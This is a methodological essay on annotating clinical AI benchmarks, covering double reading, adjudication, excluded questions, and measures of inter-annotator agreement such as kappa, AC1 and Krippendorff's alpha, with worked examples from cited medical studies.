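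Moll and colleagues followed nearly all of these steps at a university hospital in Munich and published enough detail to show what each step achieved. A senior haematologist drafted 48 question templates in consultation with four oncologists, then trained the oncologists on the questions, the answer formats and when to abstain. Each of the 100 patients was paired with five questions, for a total of 500 patient-question pairs.

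Each oncologist reviewed the records of 50 patients. Exactly two oncologists read each patient's records, and the assignments avoided pairing the same two unusually often. They read the records in the hospital software they used every day and entered their answers in a web form with drop-down lists, date fields and a box for abstaining. They could also attach the documents they had relied on. The form stored each oncologist's answers separately and showed no AI output.

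The haematologist then saw the two answers side by side, with the evidence and comments, and could choose either one or give a third answer. If only one oncologist had answered, the haematologist checked that answer against the record before accepting it. If both had abstained, the pair was removed from the dataset.

The oncologists agreed directly on 326 pairs (65.2%). Another 143 (28.6%) entered the dataset after adjudication, and the team excluded 31 (6.2%), leaving 469. A smaller test on American hospital records gave a similar rate of direct agreement, 67%. In Munich, agreement fell as the questions became harder:

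| Level | Example | Pairs asked | Pairs kept | Observed agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: look up one fact | Has the patient received dialysis? | 200 | 200 | 83.3% | 0.69 |
| 2: combine several dates | When did the patient receive carfilzomib, a myeloma drug? | 200 | 179 | 74.6% | 0.60 |
| 3: apply several criteria | Is the patient fit for a stem cell transplant? | 100 | 90 | 61.4% | 0.57 |

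The agreement figures in the table cover 443 pairs and imply about 336 agreements, ten more than the 326 counted overall. The team probably defined agreement slightly more loosely for the table.

### What the disagreements were about

The specialists' direct agreement rate was 65%, which looks worryingly low. To find out why they disagreed, the haematologist sorted the disagreements into five categories. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages of the 143 adjudicated pairs.

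| Category | What happened | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent answers | The answers differed only in wording or format | 56 (39.2%) |
| Clinically insignificant | One oncologist made a mistake that wouldn't change a clinical decision | 52 (36.4%) |
| Clinically significant | The answers would lead to different care | 12 (8.4%) |
| Ambiguous question or evidence | The question or the record allowed more than one answer | 10 (7.0%) |
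| Different level of detail | Both were right, but one was more precise | 5 (3.5%) |
| Not categorised | One oncologist abstained | 8 (5.6%) |

The raw agreement rate of 65% is therefore misleading. It would rise to 77% if the equivalent answers and those that differed only in detail counted as agreement. The oncologists differed in a clinically significant way on only 12 of the 469 pairs in the final dataset, or 2.6%.

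The 52 insignificant mistakes still matter for a benchmark, because a scoring program usually deducts as much for a trivial error as for a dangerous one. The haematologist adjudicated 145 pairs, including two that ended in abstention, and found that 56 of them, nearly two-fifths, were answers that meant the same thing. A stricter form, or a program that standardised dates and drug names first, could have saved time by removing many of these cases.

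### Checking the reference against the AI system

The team then tested an AI system that searched the records and answered the same questions. The system ran ten times, and the haematologist reviewed the run with the lowest score. In that run, 115 answers differed at least partly from the reference labels:

- 33 were clinically significant errors by the system.
- 24 were clinically insignificant errors.
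- 6 were partly correct.
- 39 were cases in which both the system's answer and the reference label were defensible.
- 11 were annotation errors, where the system was right and the reference label was wrong or incomplete.
- 2 were technical failures.

In 50 of the 115 cases (43%), the system wasn't clearly at fault. At the hardest level, this was true of 20 out of 36. The 11 annotation errors are 2.3% of all the labels, but that is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the 354 answers that matched, and the system and the oncologists could have made the same mistake in some of them.

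The haematologist knew which answer was the system's and had decided many of the reference labels. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), by contrast, three physicians judged AI answers without knowing the model, its settings or the automatic grader's verdict. As a check, Moll and colleagues had another oncologist classify 46 of the 115 cases without seeing the first classification. Kappa for agreement between the two was 0.67 with six categories and 0.80 when these were merged into three. But the second reviewer was one of the four original annotators and may have labelled some of the same cases.

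The system made errors on 12.2% of pairs, and the oncologists disagreed because of a mistake or a real difference of opinion on 13.6%. But 58% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the team counted the oncologists' disagreements before adjudication and the system's errors after it.

### One reader, a vote, a panel or a sample

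Many projects can't afford the full procedure. A simple calculation shows what they give up. Suppose every reader gets a yes/no question wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Two readers followed by an adjudicator produce a wrong label if both readers are wrong, or if they disagree and the adjudicator is wrong:

wrong labels = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p = 3p² − 2p³

A majority vote of three gives exactly the same result, because the third vote can't change anything when the first two agree. With p = 0.1:

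| Method | Readings per question | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader | 1 | 10% |
| One reader, with a fifth of the labels reviewed | 1.2 | 8% at best |
| Two readers, with a third only if they disagree | 2.18 | 2.8% |
| Three readers and a majority vote | 3 | 2.8% |

Real readers' errors aren't independent, because a badly written report can mislead both readers. A second reader therefore helps less than the table shows.

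**A single reader** is the cheapest option and lets a project label more reports. For *IndoNutriQA*, Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026) had three nutritionists answer eight fixed questions about 120 Indonesian nutrition reports, with one nutritionist per report. They note that this makes it impossible to calculate agreement. Instead, three experts, two of whom had written some of the answers, reviewed 50 items. The reviewers formally flagged three reference answers (6%) and criticised two more in their comments, bringing the total to 10%. Some of the faults were easy to verify, such as nutrient percentages that didn't add up to 100. With only 50 items reviewed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

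**A majority vote** gives no single annotator the final say, and it is quick if there are few possible answers. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), three resident physicians checked 100 reference answers. All three agreed on 90 and at least two agreed on 99, leaving one without a majority. But a vote counts opinions without comparing the reasons for them.

**A panel discussion** can bring out a fact that only one person noticed. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) draws on recordings of hospital teams discussing 611 cancer cases. In one case, an early proposal was to give a man more radiotherapy to the area where his prostate had been. The team withdrew it after the radiation oncologist pointed out that he had already received 71.8 Gy there, and eventually chose monitoring. In a vote, the radiation oncologist might have lost. But discussions take a lot of specialists' time. The median length was 17 minutes,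 so ten specialists would spend nearly three hours combined on one case. Junior members may also defer to senior ones, so a panel should record each member's answer before the discussion starts. A panel makes most sense for the few questions that an adjudicator can't settle alone.

**Reviewing a sample** measures quality with less work than a full review, but corrects only the labels in the sample. For *MSDIAGNOSIS* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese diagnosis benchmark, three university students checked every answer, and a medical expert then inspected 20% of each batch. The expert sent batches back until 95% of the labels passed. Even if 95 out of 100 sampled labels pass, the true error rate in a large batch could still be about 11%. A reviewer who sees the existing answer may also accept it too readily. *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) avoided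 this by having a second annotator redo 50 database queries from the question alone. For one query, the annotator understood the question differently and selected a different group of patients.

A project with two reviewers also needs a rule for when they disagree. In the benchmark by Cahoon and colleagues, an answer could stay if at least one of its two physician reviewers found no missing, irrelevant or invented information. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of faulty answers, this rule lets through 51% of them. Requiring both reviewers to approve would let through only 9% of faulty answers, but would also reject more good ones.

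### Keeping the original labels

*Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* (Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) uses a corpus drawn from about 20,000 Japanese case reports. Six nurses marked the phrases that matter for diagnosis, with two nurses reading each report independently. When their markings differed, the two discussed them until they agreed fully.

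The procedure was careful, but the team kept only the final version, so no one can calculate how often the nurses agreed at first or check whether one nurse in a pair usually gave way to the other. A later review of 200 cases found that eight (4%) needed at least one correction, mostly for missed phrases or wrongly placed boundaries. The review is a useful measure of the errors left after discussion, but not of how hard the task was. The authors treat their best models as equally good because the differences between them are too small to trust given the errors in the labels.

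*Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) has a similar gap. Clinicians reviewed provisional labels for 40 patients, including 4,880 facts about the patients' condition. The number of facts was the same before and after the review, but the counts of accepted, revised and rejected labels are unavailable, so it is unclear whether the clinicians rewrote many labels or approved nearly all of them.

A project can avoid this by storing each annotator's answer with the evidence and the date, then adding the adjudicator's decision as a new entry, never overwriting a label. The five categories in the Munich study exist only because the team kept these records.

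### The adjudicator as a single point of failure

The Munich haematologist drafted the questions, trained the annotators, settled their disagreements, judged how serious those disagreements were and reviewed the AI system's errors. If the haematologist misunderstood one of the criteria for a stem cell transplant, the oncologists could learn the mistake in training and agree with one another, so kappa would be high even though the labels were wrong. The haematologist would probably also miss the mistake when reviewing the system's errors.

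Adjudication alone decided 143 of the 469 labels (30%). The agreement figures suggest that this share was about a fifth for the easiest questions and at least two-fifths for the hardest. On difficult questions, the benchmark therefore partly measures how often a system agrees with one doctor. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently reviewed these decisions.

Some precautions take little effort. A second senior specialist could adjudicate a random 30 of the 145 pairs without seeing the first decision. The adjudicator could also answer each question before looking at the annotators' labels, which takes longer but makes it easier to notice when both are wrong. Several physicians could also share the role. In *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025) had two physicians label each of 570 clinical notes and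 a third decide when they disagreed. If three physicians of similar experience took turns as the third, no one person's habits would shape all the difficult labels.

### Excluding questions without an answer

All 31 pairs that the Munich team excluded came from the two harder levels, which lost about a tenth of their questions. The form may be partly responsible. It allowed "unclear" for yes/no questions, but only a stage for questions about disease stage. If a blood result was missing, the oncologists had to abstain, and the team excluded the pair.

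In 29 of the 31 pairs, both oncologists had abstained, each independently concluding that the record didn't support an answer. That agreement is stronger evidence than many of the adjudicated labels have, so these pairs could have stayed in the benchmark with the label "cannot be determined".

Over ten runs, the AI system averaged 79.6% on the 469 remaining pairs. If the 29 excluded pairs had been kept, its average on all 498 would have been between 75.0% and 80.8%, depending on how often it recognised that there was no answer.

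Exclusions can be much larger. Hou and colleagues discarded 1,276 of 3,501 cases (36%) during checking. Many of the discarded answers may have been bad, since a language model had drafted some of them. But the students kept a disputed case only if they all agreed. That rule also tends to remove cases on which competent readers differ, so the remaining cases are probably easier than the ones doctors see.

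## Calculating agreement between annotators

The 65% agreement in the Munich study is observed agreement, the share of items on which two readers gave the same answer. This measure is easy to understand, but two readers who nearly always answer "no" will often agree even if they are guessing. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Both measures depend on which items a project counts and when it treats two answers as the same.

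### Observed agreement and kappa

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) uses an invented example in which two obstetricians classify the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate. The same arithmetic applies to any yes/no label.

| | Second reader: abnormal | Second reader: normal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reader: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
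| First reader: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings, so observed agreement, Po, is 17/20 = 0.85.

Chance agreement, Pe, comes from the totals. The first reader calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the second 45%. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and both say "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time. Pe is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

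κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The obstetricians disagree on 15% of the recordings and would disagree on 48% by chance. Their disagreement is 0.31 times the chance level, so kappa is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69.

All three disagreements in the table go in the same direction because the second reader has a lower threshold for "abnormal". Kappa does not measure this direction. A clearer rule might remove all three disagreements.

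### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Moll and colleagues published observed agreement and kappa for each level of difficulty, both for Munich and for their smaller test on American records from MIMIC-IV. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement that these figures imply:

Pe = (Po − κ) / (1 − κ)

| Records and level | Items | Observed agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
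| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munich, level 1 (easiest) | 192 | 0.833 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Munich, level 2 | 168 | 0.746 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Munich, level 3 | 83 | 0.614 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| American, level 1 (easiest) | 40 | 0.750 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| American, level 2 | 32 | 0.812 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| American, level 3 | 14 | 0.786 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

On the American records, the easiest questions have by far the lowest kappa. Moll and colleagues explain that 72.5% of the answers to these questions were "False", which makes chance agreement high. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that this effect, the kappa paradox, tends to appear once one answer accounts for more than 60% of cases.

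The paradox explains only part of the lower kappa, because the oncologists also agreed less often on the American records (75%, against 83% in Munich). If chance agreement had been 0.46, as in Munich, 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.54. More disagreement therefore accounts for the fall from 0.69 to 0.54, and the lopsided answers account for the remaining fall to 0.34. With only 40 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.7, so the true value could be almost as high as in Munich.

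In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026), two language models labeled 4,967 health queries. They agreed on whom the query was about in 92.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed on whether the query needed clarification in 92.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.17 because the implied chance agreement was 0.91.

Two physicians then judged whether one model's labels were reasonable. Both approved the label for 92% to 95% of the queries, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Rajkomar and colleagues call this "genuine consensus", but their figures show only that the physicians agreed that most labels were reasonable, and never on which ones were unreasonable. The figures imply that, of 64 labels for medical risk, both physicians approved 60 and only one physician approved each of the other four. If the same physician made all four objections,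 Po and Pe are both 60/64 and kappa is exactly 0.

Separate figures for each answer make this visible. If both readers say "yes" to *a* items and "no" to *d* items, and disagree on *e* items:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + e)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + e)

The physicians' agreement is 120/124 = 0.97 on "reasonable" and 0 on "unreasonable". The obstetricians' is 0.80 on "abnormal" and 0.88 on "normal". Positive agreement equals the F1 score one annotator would get if the other's labels were the reference.

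Gwet's AC1 is another option for lopsided labels. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance agreement, which *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives as

Pe = Σ π(1 − π) / (Q − 1)

where Q is the number of possible answers, π is the share of all labels that a given answer received, and the sum runs over the answers. For a yes/no label, this equals 2π(1 − π), which gets smaller as the labels become more lopsided. If the easiest American questions are treated as "False" or not, AC1 is about 0.58, compared with a kappa of 0.34.

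AC1 is usually higher than kappa when most labels fall in one category, so the two need different standards. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The paper grades these "moderate" and "substantial" on the same scale, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using kappa's grades for AC1. A high AC1 can also obscure a real problem. It is 0.93 for the physicians' 64 risk labels, even though they never agreed on a bad one. AC1 should therefore be reported alongside kappa and the two specific agreements.

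### Ordered stages

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between stages I and II as no better than one between stages I and III. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, often the square of the number of stages between the two labels:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose two urologists each sort 90 patients into three stages, with 30 patients per stage, and disagree about 12 patients. Unweighted kappa is 0.80 whichever stages they confuse. Quadratically weighted kappa is 0.90 if all 12 disagreements are between neighbouring stages and 0.60 if all 12 are between stages I and III.

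The difference can be large on longer scales. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, Buhr, Seifen and colleagues (2025) had three ear, nose and throat consultants score treatment recommendations from 1 to 6 for medical adequacy. All three gave the same score only 21% of the time, and kappa was 0.24. But the scores were usually close, and the intraclass correlation, which counts near misses as partial agreement much as weighted kappa does, was 0.65.

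Disagreements of one stage can differ in clinical importance. If treatment changes between stages II and III, confusing them may matter more than confusing I and II. The project should therefore publish the weights along with the full table of stages. It also has to report abstentions separately, because "cannot be determined" has no position on the scale.

### More than two readers, and missing labels

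With three or more annotators, the usual approach is to average agreement over all pairs. If four of five annotators say "yes" and one says "no", 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so agreement on that item is 0.6. Fleiss' kappa averages this over all items and calculates chance agreement from all annotators' labels combined.

Average agreement can hide one annotator who labels differently from the rest. In Vanbelle and colleagues' full example, five obstetricians agree on 73% of recordings on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44. One of them calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others call 30% to 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, agreement is 88% and kappa is 0.74. The outlier isn't necessarily wrong, but the project team should find out why the outlier's labels differ before averaging them with the others'.

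Fleiss' kappa treats readers as interchangeable, whereas Cohen's kappa uses separate label frequencies for each reader. Moll and colleagues reported Cohen's kappa, but Fleiss' kappa is a better fit because different people read different reports in Munich, so there is no consistent "first" and "second" reader. The two measures give similar results unless the readers' label frequencies differ a lot.

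Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible choice because it works with any number of readers, with ordered or unordered labels, and when some readers haven't labelled every report. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with a small correction for sample size. For the two obstetricians it is 0.69, the same as Cohen's kappa to two decimal places.

Krippendorff's alpha ignores any item with only one label. This is right if the second annotator never received the report, but wrong if they read it and decided that it didn't support an answer. Projects should therefore record abstentions as labels rather than as missing data.

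### Reports with several tags

When a report can carry several tags, annotators may agree on only some of them. Counting agreement over the whole context database is misleading. If two urologists each tag a report with two of RJUA-MedDQA's 178 contexts and have none in common, they still count as agreeing on the 174 that neither chose, or 98%.

It is better to compare only the tags that someone used:

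set overlap = tags in both lists / tags in either list

F1 = 2 × tags in both lists / (tags in first list + tags in second list)

If one urologist records an enlarged prostate and bladder stones, and the other records both plus prostatitis, the overlap is 2/3 = 0.67 and F1 is 4/5 = 0.80. The share of reports with identical lists is a stricter measure, and under it this report would be a disagreement. If both lists are empty, the overlap and F1 formulas divide zero by zero, so the project needs a rule for this case. Counting it as full agreement makes sense, since both urologists found nothing to tag.

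Overlap between expert annotators can be low. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, three doctors chose diagnosis codes for the same patients. Only 18% of the codes were chosen by all three doctors, 30% were chosen by two, and 52% by just one. The doctors' lists varied in length, so some of the disagreement reflects how thorough each doctor was rather than conflicting diagnoses.

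Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, extend Fleiss' kappa to several tags. They calculate observed and chance agreement for each tag, then pool them:

κ = Σ (Po − Pe) / Σ (1 − Pe)

A tag that nobody used adds zero to both sums, so a large database can't inflate the result. A tag that everyone attached to every report also adds nothing, although agreement on it is perfect. The method can also handle tags that depend on one another. If only one annotator tags prostate cancer, only that annotator has a reason to add its stage. The calculation leaves the other annotator out of the stage comparison, so the disagreement about the diagnosis doesn't count twice.

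### Agreement on tags and on meaning

All these measures compare the recorded tags, not what the annotators meant by them. If one urologist tags a report "Mild Anemia" and another uses a duplicate entry called "Low haemoglobin", the calculation counts a disagreement even though they read the report the same way.

*CUILESS2016* is a set of phrases from clinical notes, coded using SNOMED CT, a very large standard vocabulary of medical terms. Two annotators with medical training reviewed their disagreements and judged whether the differing codes had the same meaning. Agreement rose to 71.6% when they counted equivalent codes as matches. Because the annotators were judging their own disagreements, someone else might have accepted fewer codes as equivalent.

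The search tool can also affect agreement. In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, three physicians coded the same material with two different search programs and agreed fully on 44% of the codes with one and 53% with the other. Low agreement on tags may therefore reflect difficulty finding the right entry rather than disagreement about the patient.

Broad titles such as "Renal Cysts Treatment" cause the opposite error. If two urologists attached this title to the same 50 reports, but on 15 of them one meant needle drainage and the other surgery, agreement on the title would be 100% and agreement on the treatment 70%. The difference would be visible only if they recorded the treatment separately.

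Researchers should publish agreement both on the exact tags and after merging equivalent ones. They should fix the list of equivalents before anyone calculates agreement, because otherwise they may be tempted to merge whichever tags raise it. Preferably, the list should come from a specialist who hasn't seen which annotator chose which tag.

### How the choice of items changes the figure

In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries*, Lanz, Datseris and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of 1,596 hospital reports in six languages. Clinicians answered questions from a stroke registry's form about each report and skipped those that didn't apply. Two annotators independently read ten of the reports. They gave the same answer to 408 (92.1%) of the 443 questions they both answered.

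On another 139 questions, only one annotator answered, because they disagreed about whether the question applied. If these count as disagreements, agreement is 408 out of 582, or 70%. If questions that both annotators skipped counted as agreements, the figure would rise again, perhaps above 90%, because most of the form's 238 questions are optional.

| What counts | Agreements | Items | Observed agreement |
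| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions both answered | 408 | 443 | 92% |
| Questions at least one answered | 408 | 582 | 70% |

For a benchmark that asks only questions the annotator answered, 92% measures how repeatable the answers are, and 70% measures how repeatable the whole process is, including the choice of questions. An AI system that has to decide whether a question applies should be compared with the 70% figure.

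Even the 92% is uncertain. If answers from the same report had a correlation of 0.05, the 443 questions would provide about as much information as 140 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 4.5 percentage points instead of 2.5. The ten reports may also be unusual, since they average 58 questions answered by at least one annotator, compared with about 114 per report in the full dataset. And 64% of the answers in the full dataset have no supporting text in the report, often because they are default values, on which annotators can easily agree.

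The Munich figures have a smaller gap of this kind, covering 192 of the 200 pairs at the easiest level. Counting the missing eight as disagreements would lower observed agreement from 83% to 80%.

### How many reports to read twice

The number depends on how precise the result needs to be. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* gives an approximate formula for the margin of error of kappa with two readers and *n* items:

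margin of error = 1.96 × √(Po(1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe)

The table applies it to a yes/no label with a true kappa of 0.70, assuming one question per report.

| Split of labels | Observed agreement | Reports for ±0.20 | Reports for ±0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% yes, 50% no | 0.85 | 49 | 196 |
| 10% yes, 90% no | 0.95 | 152 | 606 |
| 5% yes, 95% no | 0.97 | 295 | 1,179 |

About 50 reports read by two annotators are enough for a rough estimate of agreement on a balanced label, and about 200 for a reasonably precise one. Rare findings need far more. A project can save effort by including more reports likely to contain the finding, but this changes both chance agreement and kappa, so the project should report the proportions it used.

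The project should choose the other reports at random from the whole annotation period. Annotators tend to be most careful during a pilot, and their habits can change later.

Adding readers reduces the number of reports needed, but not the total number of readings. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that, if 35% of cases are abnormal, measuring an observed agreement of 80% to within five percentage points takes 144 cases with three readers (432 readings) or 95 cases with eight (760 readings). More readers are still useful for learning how much specialists in general differ, because three people may happen to share the same habits.

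These formulas don't cover every measure. For ordered scales with several readers, *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* simulates data to find the necessary sample size. *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score* had no specific method for Krippendorff's alpha, so it used one for kappa to calculate a sample size of 102 patients.

The simple margin of error for kappa is unreliable when there are fewer than about 30 reports or when agreement is above 0.90. Some statistical programs calculate it as if the true kappa were zero, which Vanbelle and colleagues warn usually makes the interval too narrow. A bootstrap is often safer. It draws reports from the sample at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates kappa thousands of times to see how much it varies. Drawing whole reports instead of single questions also accounts for the relationship between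 answers from the same report.

### What to report

No single figure suits every kind of label.

| Label | Main figures | Also report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no finding | Observed agreement, kappa, positive and negative agreement | The two-by-two table; AC1 if the labels are lopsided |
| One diagnosis from a list | Observed agreement; Cohen's kappa for two fixed readers, otherwise Fleiss' kappa or alpha | Which diagnoses the readers confused |
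| Stage | Exact agreement, weighted kappa | The weights and the full table of stages |
| Several tags | Share of identical lists, F1 or set overlap | Pooled kappa; agreement after merging equivalent tags |
| Free-text advice | Share of answers that a specialist judges equivalent | The rules for equivalence, and whether the specialist knew who wrote each answer |
| Abstention | The same figures as for a yes/no finding | How many items only one reader answered |

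Every agreement score needs a confidence interval, the number of reports and questions it is based on, and a statement of which items the project left out. The scores should be calculated from the labels annotators gave before any discussion or adjudication.

*A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) covers 164 studies published between January 2015 and October 2019. Only 56 (34%) reported agreement between annotators, and 75 gave no details of annotation at all. Some of those 75 may not have needed annotators because they took their labels from existing codes. But 89 studies used at least two annotators, so at least 33 of them could probably have calculated agreement and didn't report it. Reported kappa values ranged from 0.43 to 1, but they are hard to compare because some studies measured agreement on sentences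 and others on whole reports or patients.

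## Whether shared contexts and tags make labels more consistent

Jin and colleagues credit tagging reports from a shared database with "significantly boosting annotation efficiency and consistency". To support the claim about consistency, they would need to show how often their five urologists agreed with and without the database. They publish neither figure and don't say whether two urologists ever labelled the same report. The peer checks they describe covered the transcribed contents of the reports, not the clinical labels. No later paper or reply seems to have supplied the figures.

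The claim is still plausible. Urologists who choose from a list of titles can't disagree just because they word the same answer differently, as the oncologists did in 39% of the adjudicated cases in the Munich myeloma study. A shared context gives everyone the same threshold, so two urologists won't grade the same anaemia differently because one follows the WHO criteria and the other the Chinese criteria. Urologists can also see the entries their colleagues have written, so they are less likely to decide the same point differently. Because a tag records the reason for a label, a reviewer can tell whether the urologist misread the report or followed a bad rule.

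Visible reasons make errors easier to find. Common wording, thresholds and precedents raise agreement whether or not the labels are right.

### The cost of a wrong context

Suppose two urologists each choose one of two answers for the same 100 reports, and each answer is correct for half of the reports. Without a database, they make ten careless mistakes in total, all on different reports. With a database, they make no careless mistakes, but one context contains a wrong threshold, and both urologists attach it to the same ten reports. An adjudicator who is right nine times out of ten settles any disagreements.

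| | Ten scattered errors | One wrong context on ten reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reports sent to the adjudicator | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong labels at the end | 1 | 10 |

Both agreement figures are higher with the database, although it leaves ten times as many wrong labels. If only one urologist read each report, the careless mistakes would leave about five wrong labels and the wrong context would still leave ten. Double reading catches most careless mistakes, so a database helps less in a project where every report is already read twice.

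Testing an AI system can also fail to reveal the error. In Munich, the system's differing answers led the haematologist to 11 faulty labels. But in RJUA-MedDQA, a system that follows a wrong context gives the same wrong answer as the urologists and is marked correct. Running the system without the contexts as well would help. If a strong system then keeps giving a different answer from the urologists' on questions that share a tag, a urologist should check the entry.

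A shared error is easier to correct, though, than scattered errors, which have to be found one at a time. If an independent specialist rereads 20 of the 100 reports, there is a 90% chance that they include at least one of the ten affected reports, and the specialist can use its tag to find the other nine. But the specialist must work without the database, or they will probably repeat the mistake.

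The same risk arises when a project relies on one person's rules, as the Munich study did. A single urology expert calibrated the medical logic for RJUA-SPs, a related urology benchmark described in *Towards Automatic Evaluation for LLMs' Clinical Capabilities* (2024).

### A controlled test of shared rules

A psychiatric study that measured accuracy as well as consistency offers a close parallel. In *The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11*, Claudino, Pike and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 2,288 mental health professionals to diagnose eating disorders using either the existing WHO guidelines (ICD-10) or the proposed ones (ICD-11). Each participant diagnosed two written cases for which experts had already agreed on the correct diagnosis.

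The new guidelines added an entry for binge eating disorder. Under the old ones, the experts accepted any of four diagnoses for a patient with this condition, and the clinicians' answers were scattered:

| Diagnosis under ICD-10 | Share of clinicians |
| --- | --- |
| Overeating associated with other psychological disturbances | 31.3% |
| Atypical bulimia nervosa | 23.3% |
| Eating disorder, unspecified | 12.7% |
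| Other eating disorder | 3.3% |
| Something else (counted as wrong) | 29.3% |

Given these shares, two clinicians picked at random would have given the same diagnosis at most 26% of the time. With the new guidelines, 78% of clinicians chose binge eating disorder, so at least 61% of pairs would have agreed. Accuracy rose much less, from 71% to 78%, which could be due to chance. Most of the gain in agreement came from having one name for the condition, which is also the most likely benefit of RJUA-MedDQA's titles.

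The new guidelines clearly improved accuracy for some other cases. In one comparison, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 77% to 89% for an underweight girl who avoided certain foods because of their taste or texture.

But one new rule led many clinicians to the same wrong answer. Under this rule, patients keep the diagnosis of anorexia until they have been recovered for at least a year. Only 38% of clinicians correctly gave no diagnosis to a patient who had passed that point, while 53% still diagnosed anorexia. At these rates, two clinicians would both be right 15% of the time and both diagnose anorexia 28% of the time, so they would be wrong in about two-thirds of the cases where they agreed.

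Nearly all of the 69 clinicians who made this mistake knew that more than a year had passed. Only 15 changed their answer after going through the criteria one by one. WHO later refined the rule. The rule may not have been the only cause of the mistake, since Claudino and colleagues don't give a separate ICD-10 result for this patient, and they suggest that some clinicians may not have realised the question was about the current diagnosis.

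The study compared new rules with old ones rather than with no rules, and its cases were short descriptions written to test particular points. Real reports are messier, so the gains from a shared database could be smaller.

### When written criteria aren't enough

The field trials of DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual for mental disorders, show that written criteria sometimes produce little agreement. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions and recorded the symptoms on a computer checklist. Kappa was only 0.28 for major depression in adults, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across the four centres, but it was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

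PTSD and depression both had written criteria, and according to an editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, the working group had left those for depression unchanged from the previous edition. A centre in Houston tested both diagnoses on the same group of patients and found a kappa of 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression, so the type of patient doesn't explain the gap either.

Clinicians disagreed partly because many patients had several conditions. One clinician might record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while another might attribute all the symptoms to PTSD, so they would agree only on PTSD. Two urologists could similarly disagree about whether to record bladder stones separately from the enlarged prostate that caused them, even if both accept every context in the database.

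The trials also tested a new diagnosis for mixed anxiety and depression, but its kappa in adults was −0.004, no better than chance. Binge eating disorder had covered patients who didn't fit any existing diagnosis, whereas the mixed diagnosis lay between two existing ones, so clinicians had another boundary to disagree about. A new context is probably more useful when no existing context fits a report than when two already fit it fairly well.

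A kappa of 0.28 is too low an estimate of agreement for annotators working with reports, because a patient can tell two interviewers different things, while annotators who read the same document at least start from the same facts. Standardising the questions doesn't eliminate disagreement alone, just as a shared vocabulary didn't for the physicians who coded clinical text in SNOMED CT. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers used a computer-assisted script to interview 60 people twice, about nine days apart. Kappa ranged from 0.30 for social anxiety disorder to 0.90 for PTSD.

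### Refining the rules on sample reports

Radiology provides an example closer to RJUA-MedDQA. In *Automated Detection of Cancer-Suspicious Findings in Japanese Radiology Reports* (Sugimoto, Wada and colleagues, 2025), two experienced physicians read CT reports and decided, for each part of the body, whether the findings called for high-priority action, low-priority action or no action. They often disagreed at first because their knowledge and experience differed. The team repeatedly gave them sample reports and refined the guideline. On the 900 test reports, which came from six hospitals, kappa was 0.913 for whole reports and 0.855 for individual parts of the body.

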